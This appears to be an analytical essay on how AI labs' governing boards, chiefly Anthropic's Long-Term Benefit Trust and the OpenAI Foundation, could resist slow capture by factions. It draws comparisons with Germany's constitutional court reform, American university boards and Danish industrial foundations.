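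Critics object that the arrangement leaves power with insiders. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally won't be able to affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Investors therefore can't force the founders to take more risks for profit, or fewer. If the founders lost interest in safety, the main check on them would be the trust, which has five seats, one of them empty when Anthropic filed. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

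Shareholders can normally register a complaint by putting a proposal to the annual meeting. Such proposals are usually not binding, and at Anthropic they would seldom pass. If holders of 80% of the Class A stock backed one and the founders opposed it, it would get about 40% of the vote. That would still embarrass the company, but future proposals may not reach the ballot. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, proposed to abolish the federal rule that lets shareholders place proposals in a company's voting papers. The Corporation Law Council's *White Paper on Stockholder Proposals* (2026) contains a draft Delaware law to replace it. Under the draft, companies worth $100 billion or more would have to accept up to three proposals a year, with priority for those whose backers owned the most stock. A small group of shareholders worried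 about AI safety could easily lose its place to a big fund with other concerns.

Going public made it much easier for investors to sue over how the directors balance profit against the public purpose. At an unlisted company, Delaware requires the plaintiffs to own 2% of the stock, which would have been worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the offering. Now that Anthropic is listed, a group of shareholders with $2 million of stock can sue. They would probably still lose, because the law gives directors so much discretion. Somebody harmed by one of Anthropic's models who owns no stock in the company could not bring the claim, although the trust exists partly for that person's benefit.

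## Which appointment rules resist slow capture

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and any three of the five control the trust. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down laws and ban political parties, has sixteen judges who each serve a single term of up to twelve years. German lawmakers tightened the court's rules in 2024 because they feared a future government might try to take it over. Most of those rules could also work on the board of an AI lab, though each has a drawback.

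### Long single terms

Doubling term lengths doubles an appointer's wait for a majority, and banning second terms removes a member's reason to please the appointer. German judges get a single twelve-year term and must retire at 68, according to The Swiss Times' *Reform of the German Constitutional Court adopted*. A judge elected at 60 therefore has to leave after eight years, so whoever elects an older candidate can fill the seat again sooner.

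Long terms have a mixed record, mainly because people leave early. Federal Reserve governors have fourteen-year terms, but recent presidents have appointed a majority of the board in about half the time those terms imply. A charter can't make anyone stay, so a lab that wanted trustees to serve for nine or twelve years would have to pay them well and give them staff, or accept that many would resign halfway through.

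A ban on renewal can also speed up a takeover. On a Southern Baptist seminary board, giving every eligible trustee a second term would have delayed a conservative majority by about three years. But the appointer decides who gets a second term, so a board can't count on that delay.

The main drawback of long terms is that poor appointees also stay longer. Under the six-year terms that Governor Spanberger vetoed, a Virginia university could have been stuck with a disruptive appointee for six years instead of four before the seat came up again.

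### Several appointers

If one appointer fills every seat, longer terms only delay capture. Dividing the seats among several appointers can stop any one of them from ever gaining a majority. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has two panels of eight judges, called senates. In each senate, the Bundestag (the elected parliament) chooses four judges and the Bundesrat (which represents the state governments) chooses the other four, according to Akarinohon's *Federal Constitutional Court*.

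If one appointer filled every seat on a five-member board with one-year terms, a new majority could take over within a year. Anthropic's trust has the same number of seats and the same term length, but its trustees fill the seats themselves, so an outsider would need their votes.

The second board has nine seats. Each member serves a single nine-year term, one term ends each year, and three separate bodies, A, B and C, take turns filling the vacancy. Each body fills three seats, so none can appoint the five members needed for a majority. If a member leaves early, the body that chose that member names a replacement to finish the term, so resignations don't change the division of seats.

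Suppose A and B both get new leaders who want a different board, and none of the nine sitting members agrees with them. Together they fill two of every three vacancies. If they start just after an appointment and A's turn is next, the order is A, B, C, A, B, C, A, and their fifth ally joins after seven years. It also takes seven years if B is next, but eight if C is.

| Board | One appointer acting alone | Two appointers acting together |
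|---|---|---|
| Five one-year seats, one appointer | Within 1 year | Not applicable |
| Nine nine-year seats, one appointer | 5 years | Not applicable |
| Nine nine-year seats, three appointers | Never | 7 or 8 years |

With one appointer, the longer terms raise the time needed to appoint a majority from one year to five. Only dividing the seats among several appointers prevents any one of them from appointing a majority alone.

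Early departures would shorten the longest wait. If members stayed four and a half years on average, two allied appointers would have five seats in a little under four years.

The appointers also have to be independent of one another. At New College of Florida, the governor appointed some trustees directly and chose most members of the state board that appointed many of the others. In North Carolina, the legislature passed a law taking over the governor's appointments to campus boards.

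Divided appointments make it harder to blame anyone for a bad board, and members may see themselves as delegates sent to bargain for whoever appointed them. An AI lab would also have trouble finding three bodies that are independent of it, likely to exist in twenty years, and willing to take on the job. A scientific academy might qualify, but a university that relied on the lab for research money would not.

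### Two-thirds elections

Both German chambers elect judges by a two-thirds vote, so the largest party usually has to propose candidates some of its opponents will accept. Southern Baptist messengers approved trustees by simple majority. If they had needed a two-thirds vote, and had divided over trustees as they did over the presidency, the conservatives would have had to bargain with moderates over each slate. Similarly, in the model by Alon and colleagues, requiring one vote more than a simple majority was enough to limit a committee's drift.

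On a small board, rounding can cancel the effect of a two-thirds requirement. When one of Anthropic's five trustees leaves, four remain to elect a successor. A majority of four is three votes, and two-thirds of four also rounds up to three. The requirement would change nothing unless the trust had more members or required all four to agree. On the OpenAI Foundation's board of eleven, the ten remaining directors would need seven votes instead of six.

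A two-thirds rule for appointments would make deadlock more common. Deadlock kept seats empty on OpenAI's board in 2023 even without such a rule.

The two sides can also avoid deadlock by trading seats, so that each gets a loyal supporter and neither has to accept a moderate. Something like this happened in the US Senate, which increasingly confirmed commissioners in pairs, one for each party.

### Deadlines and a fallback appointer

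A party with more than a third of the votes in one chamber of Germany's legislature can block every candidate for the Federal Constitutional Court that the chamber considers. In July 2024 the governing parties and the largest opposition group agreed on a workaround, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Federal Constitutional Court*. If one chamber fails to elect a judge in time, the law can let the other chamber elect one. The outgoing judge stays in office until then, so the seat isn't left empty.

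Stephan Brandner of the hard-right party AfD told parliament that the plan was meant to "eliminate strong political new forces". Brussels Signal (2024) also reports his complaint that its supporters were setting aside the principle of two-thirds majorities. He had a point about the veto, because the older parties had held it for decades and were weakening it just as new parties were growing strong enough to use it. But the change doesn't let a bare majority choose judges, because the second chamber also needs a two-thirds majority.

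Two of the American boards had no fallback for filling empty seats. George Mason University's board lost its quorum because one side could reject appointees but not replace them, and the trust's directors at Anthropic lost their majority because a seat went unfilled. A deadline probably helped at OpenAI, which appointed Paul Christiano shortly before it was required to have a second director who was not on the company's board.

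If a second appointer fills a seat when the first fails to, anyone who prefers the second appointer has a reason to stall. Suppose the power to fill an empty seat on Anthropic's trust passed to the founders after 90 days. If two of four trustees sided with the founders, they could block every candidate until then and get the one they wanted. The second appointer should therefore be someone neither side expects to favor it. A court might work, or a body that has to meet the same two-thirds requirement, as in Germany.

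### Dismissal for cause

The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision against for-cause removal rested on the president's power over the executive branch, so it doesn't stop a private company or trust from adopting a rule that board members can be removed only for cause.

How much a for-cause removal rule protects board members depends on who decides whether there is cause. In Virginia the governor decides, which made it easy for Spanberger to dismiss the head of Virginia Tech's board. Courts, by contrast, could review the attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve. At a lab, an outside arbitrator or a Delaware court could decide, but directors who want a colleague removed could not do so impartially.

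Requiring grounds to dismiss a board member achieves little if terms are as short as those of Anthropic's trustees, because a majority without such grounds could wait for the member's term to end and then decline to renew it.

The main drawback of allowing dismissal only for cause is that nobody can dismiss a member for being mistaken, even one who badly misjudges the danger of a new model, as long as they work hard and follow the rules. A dispute over the grounds for a dismissal could also end up in court just when the board needs to act.

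### Fixed size and a locked charter

Fixing the number of seats would have stopped Dartmouth's trustees from adding eight seats to keep their majority. At OpenAI in 2023, departures shifted control, so a fixed number would have helped only if the rules had also required the directors to fill the empty seats.

Germany's parliament used to set the size of the constitutional court by ordinary law, so a bare majority could have added judges. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior (2024) explains that the constitution now fixes the number of judges and senates and guarantees the court's control over its own procedures. Changing these rules takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Fixing a board's size can prevent sensible growth, but a charter can allow new seats if it divides them in the same proportions as the existing ones.

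If one side can amend the charter alone, it can remove any of the rules in this section. A consent clause forbids such one-sided amendments, but the Missouri Baptist Convention waited seventeen years for the courts to enforce two of its consent clauses.

The German amendment leaves an important rule, the two-thirds requirement for electing judges, in ordinary law, so a simple majority in parliament could repeal it. ConstitutionNet's *Resilience lite* (2024) calls the amendment half-hearted and argues that an illiberal majority could still use the remaining weaknesses against the court. The damage would be limited because the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of the judges. A Bundestag majority that repealed the rule could fill only the Bundestag's half, and only as the judges' terms ended, unless it also had enough votes in the Bundesrat.

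OpenAI's appointment rules are partly locked. Under a charter provision quoted in its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company needs the Foundation's consent for changes that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the special shares through which the Foundation chooses the company's directors. This protects the Foundation from the company's other shareholders, but the Foundation's own directors can give that consent. In Missouri, by contrast, the trustees who wanted to change the charter needed approval from a separate body, the convention.

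Morley and colleagues explain that the shareholders' original power to overrule Anthropic's trust was meant to become harder to use over time. This is a good principle for an untested design, because the founders can easily correct early mistakes before the rules become difficult to change. But it works only if the company keeps to the schedule, and Anthropic had adopted a different override by the time it went public.

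Rules that are hard to change protect whoever is in control, as the Southern Baptist Convention's sole membership does, but they can still be changed. Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* notes that the Bundestag approved the amendment on December 19, 2024, three days after it had voted no confidence in the chancellor. Parties about to fight an election could still form a two-thirds majority for a change most of them wanted.

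### Jobs after the board

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went straight from Anthropic's trust to a senior job at the company. A waiting period of two or three years would make the prospect of such a job a much weaker incentive for overseers to favor the company. The rule would be easier to enforce if the company promised not to hire former overseers during that period than if each overseer promised not to accept a job. To be effective, it would also have to cover consulting contracts, investments and jobs at the company's largest partners.

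The evidence for such a ban is thinner than for the other rules. Gormley's study of broadcasting regulators covered their previous jobs, not the jobs they hoped to get next.

Anthropic has already accepted the principle behind a waiting period. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements designed to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, and the prospect of a job there is a financial interest.

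A ban would make recruitment harder. People who understand advanced AI well enough to oversee a lab are also the people labs want to hire, and many would refuse a part-time seat that barred them from working for several employers. Limiting the ban to the lab they oversee would make recruitment easier, and so would paying them during the waiting period.

### Rules that outsiders can enforce

A board's majority has little reason to enforce rules that protect the minority, so someone outside the board has to know the rules and have the right to sue. The Missouri convention and nine Virginia senators won in court because they had that right. But a slow capture may not break any rules, and even when someone alleges a breach, a court may refuse to decide, as in the Southern Baptist case of 1987.

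Both labs have gaps in their protections against capture. Two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises, but they learn about most changes to the Foundation's board only after they happen. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. She thought OpenAI's agreement with California was stronger than earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worried that directors who sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

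*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that Anthropic and some of its long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust. These are largely the people whose interests the trustees are supposed to balance against the public's. They might sue trustees who damaged the business, but they have less reason to sue trustees who became too accommodating.

Giving more people the right to sue would cost money and could help a lab's rivals. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, has spent years in court with OpenAI. A charter could avoid these problems by naming one outside enforcer, and Denmark does something similar by law.

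### The Danish foundations

Danish industrial foundations are nonprofits that own businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The foundations have no owners, and each one's charter determines how its directors are chosen. Many boards elect their own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's does. Others are chosen by an outside body, such as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, which elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board.

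A state agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises the foundations. Their boards need official consent to change their charters, and the agency can dismiss directors who prove unfit. This is much stronger oversight than the advance notice OpenAI owes California and Delaware.

Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, compared accounting data from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. Foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those with personal owners or widely scattered shareholders. Economists might expect them to do badly, because the people in charge gain little from higher profits and no shareholder can replace them.

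*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundations keep their companies longer than other owners do. These companies also borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive at higher rates.

These results are some evidence against Fried and Reiter's worry that guardians with no personal stake will harm a company. They don't prove that foundation ownership makes companies survive longer. Founders may tend to leave strong companies to foundations and sell weak ones, and low debt makes any company less likely to fail.

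The studies also provide little evidence about capture. A board that dismisses managers less often may be patient, or the managers may have quietly filled it with friends, and the two would look the same in these data. A company's survival also does not show that its foundation kept to its purpose.

The supervision may matter as much as the boards. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) treats foundation law and government supervision as parts of the system, so the Danish results don't show how a self-perpetuating board does without them. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen also writes that the model requires "exceptional leadership and robust governance". The Carlsberg Foundation, one of these foundations, gave Thomsen a grant of about a million Danish kroner (*Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*, 2020). The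 grant came after the studies above, so it could not have influenced them, but it is relevant to readers of his later work.

### When the board is wrong

Rules that slow down a faction also slow down a legitimate correction. Two appointers need seven or eight years to change the nine-seat board, whether they want to loosen its standards or replace members who are failing. If only one appointer sees the problem, that appointer can never fix it. For-cause removal wouldn't help if the members were honest but wrong, and a locked charter would stop anyone from changing the rules to remove them sooner.

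This is a serious objection for any board, and the speed of AI makes it stronger. A nine-year term that began in December 2017 would end in December 2026. When it began, OpenAI had no for-profit subsidiary and Anthropic did not exist. The next nine years could bring even more change. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, its core business plan. By the middle of their terms, members chosen for their knowledge of today's models might understand little about the models they were overseeing.

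A board with slow turnover can still make decisions quickly. Members with nine-year terms can halt a release in an afternoon, hire new experts every year and change their minds when the evidence changes. But people often don't notice when their views are out of date, and a board that chooses its own advisers may choose ones who agree with it.

Shorter terms answer more of the objection. Suppose the nine members served single three-year terms, with three ending each year, one for each appointer. No appointer could ever hold more than three seats, as before. This permanent protection against a single appointer comes from dividing the seats, so a lab could keep it without nine-year terms. But two appointers acting together would gain two seats a year and have six of the nine after three years. Shorter terms would also require a constant search for new members, who would leave soon after learning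 the job and would be thinking about their next one almost from the start.

A charter could also let the three appointers dismiss the whole board at once if they all agreed. They would probably agree if the board had failed badly enough, and a faction would have to win over all three to abuse the power. Anthropic's override also requires agreement, but between two groups of insiders.

Fast progress in AI is also a reason to fear boards that a faction can take over quickly. If one release could do lasting damage, a faction wouldn't need control for long, and a board with five one-year seats might be captured too soon. How long a takeover should take therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. A stubbornly cautious board could drive away a lab's customers and delay useful products, including medicines, while a captured board could approve a model that causes irreversible harm. Anyone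 who takes the second danger seriously should want a takeover to require at least a few years, but nine years seems hard to justify given how much has changed since 2017.

### Proposals and current practice

Before OpenAI's restructuring closed, petitioners asked California's attorney general to stop it and move the nonprofit's assets to one or more separate organisations. Their petition, hosted on the San Francisco Foundation's website, called for a "genuinely independent board of directors", which would have ended the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's. But if the new board had elected its own successors, its independence would have depended on whom its first members chose.

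*Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article, proposes requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety, as OpenAI already does. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group at OpenAI assesses each model's risks, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee that can overrule him is therefore a real check. Requiring one by law would stop a company from abolishing it, but the committee would still be open to slow capture if an ordinary majority of the board could replace its members, as OpenAI's board did within four months in 2024.

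Disclosure would be the easiest change. In October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish its trust agreement and the related voting agreement. Publishing them would let outsiders see how many votes a takeover needed and notice when the rules changed, though it would not stop a faction from taking control.

The table compares the OpenAI Foundation's board with Anthropic's trust. For OpenAI, it uses the 2016 bylaws where no later rule is known. "Partly" means a rule exists, but the overseers or the people they oversee can get around it.

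| Rule | OpenAI Foundation's board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Long single terms | No: one year, renewable | No: one year, renewable |
| Several independent appointers | No: directors elect one another | No: trustees elect one another after consulting the company |
| Supermajority selection | No: simple majority | No: simple majority |
| For-cause removal | No: directors can remove one another without cause | No effective protection: trustees can decline to renew a colleague each year |
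| Deadline and fallback for vacancies | Partly: one deadline, for a second director outside the company's board, and no fallback | None known |
| Fixed size | No: directors set the number | Partly: five seats, but often only three or four trustees |
| Limits on later jobs | None known | None known: one trustee became an executive in 2026 |
| Lock on charter changes | Partly: shareholders can't weaken the Foundation's special shares without its consent, but the Foundation can give it | Partly: founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
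| Published rules an outsider can enforce | Partly: two attorneys general can enforce published commitments | Partly: the prospectus describes the structure, and some shareholders can enforce the trust |
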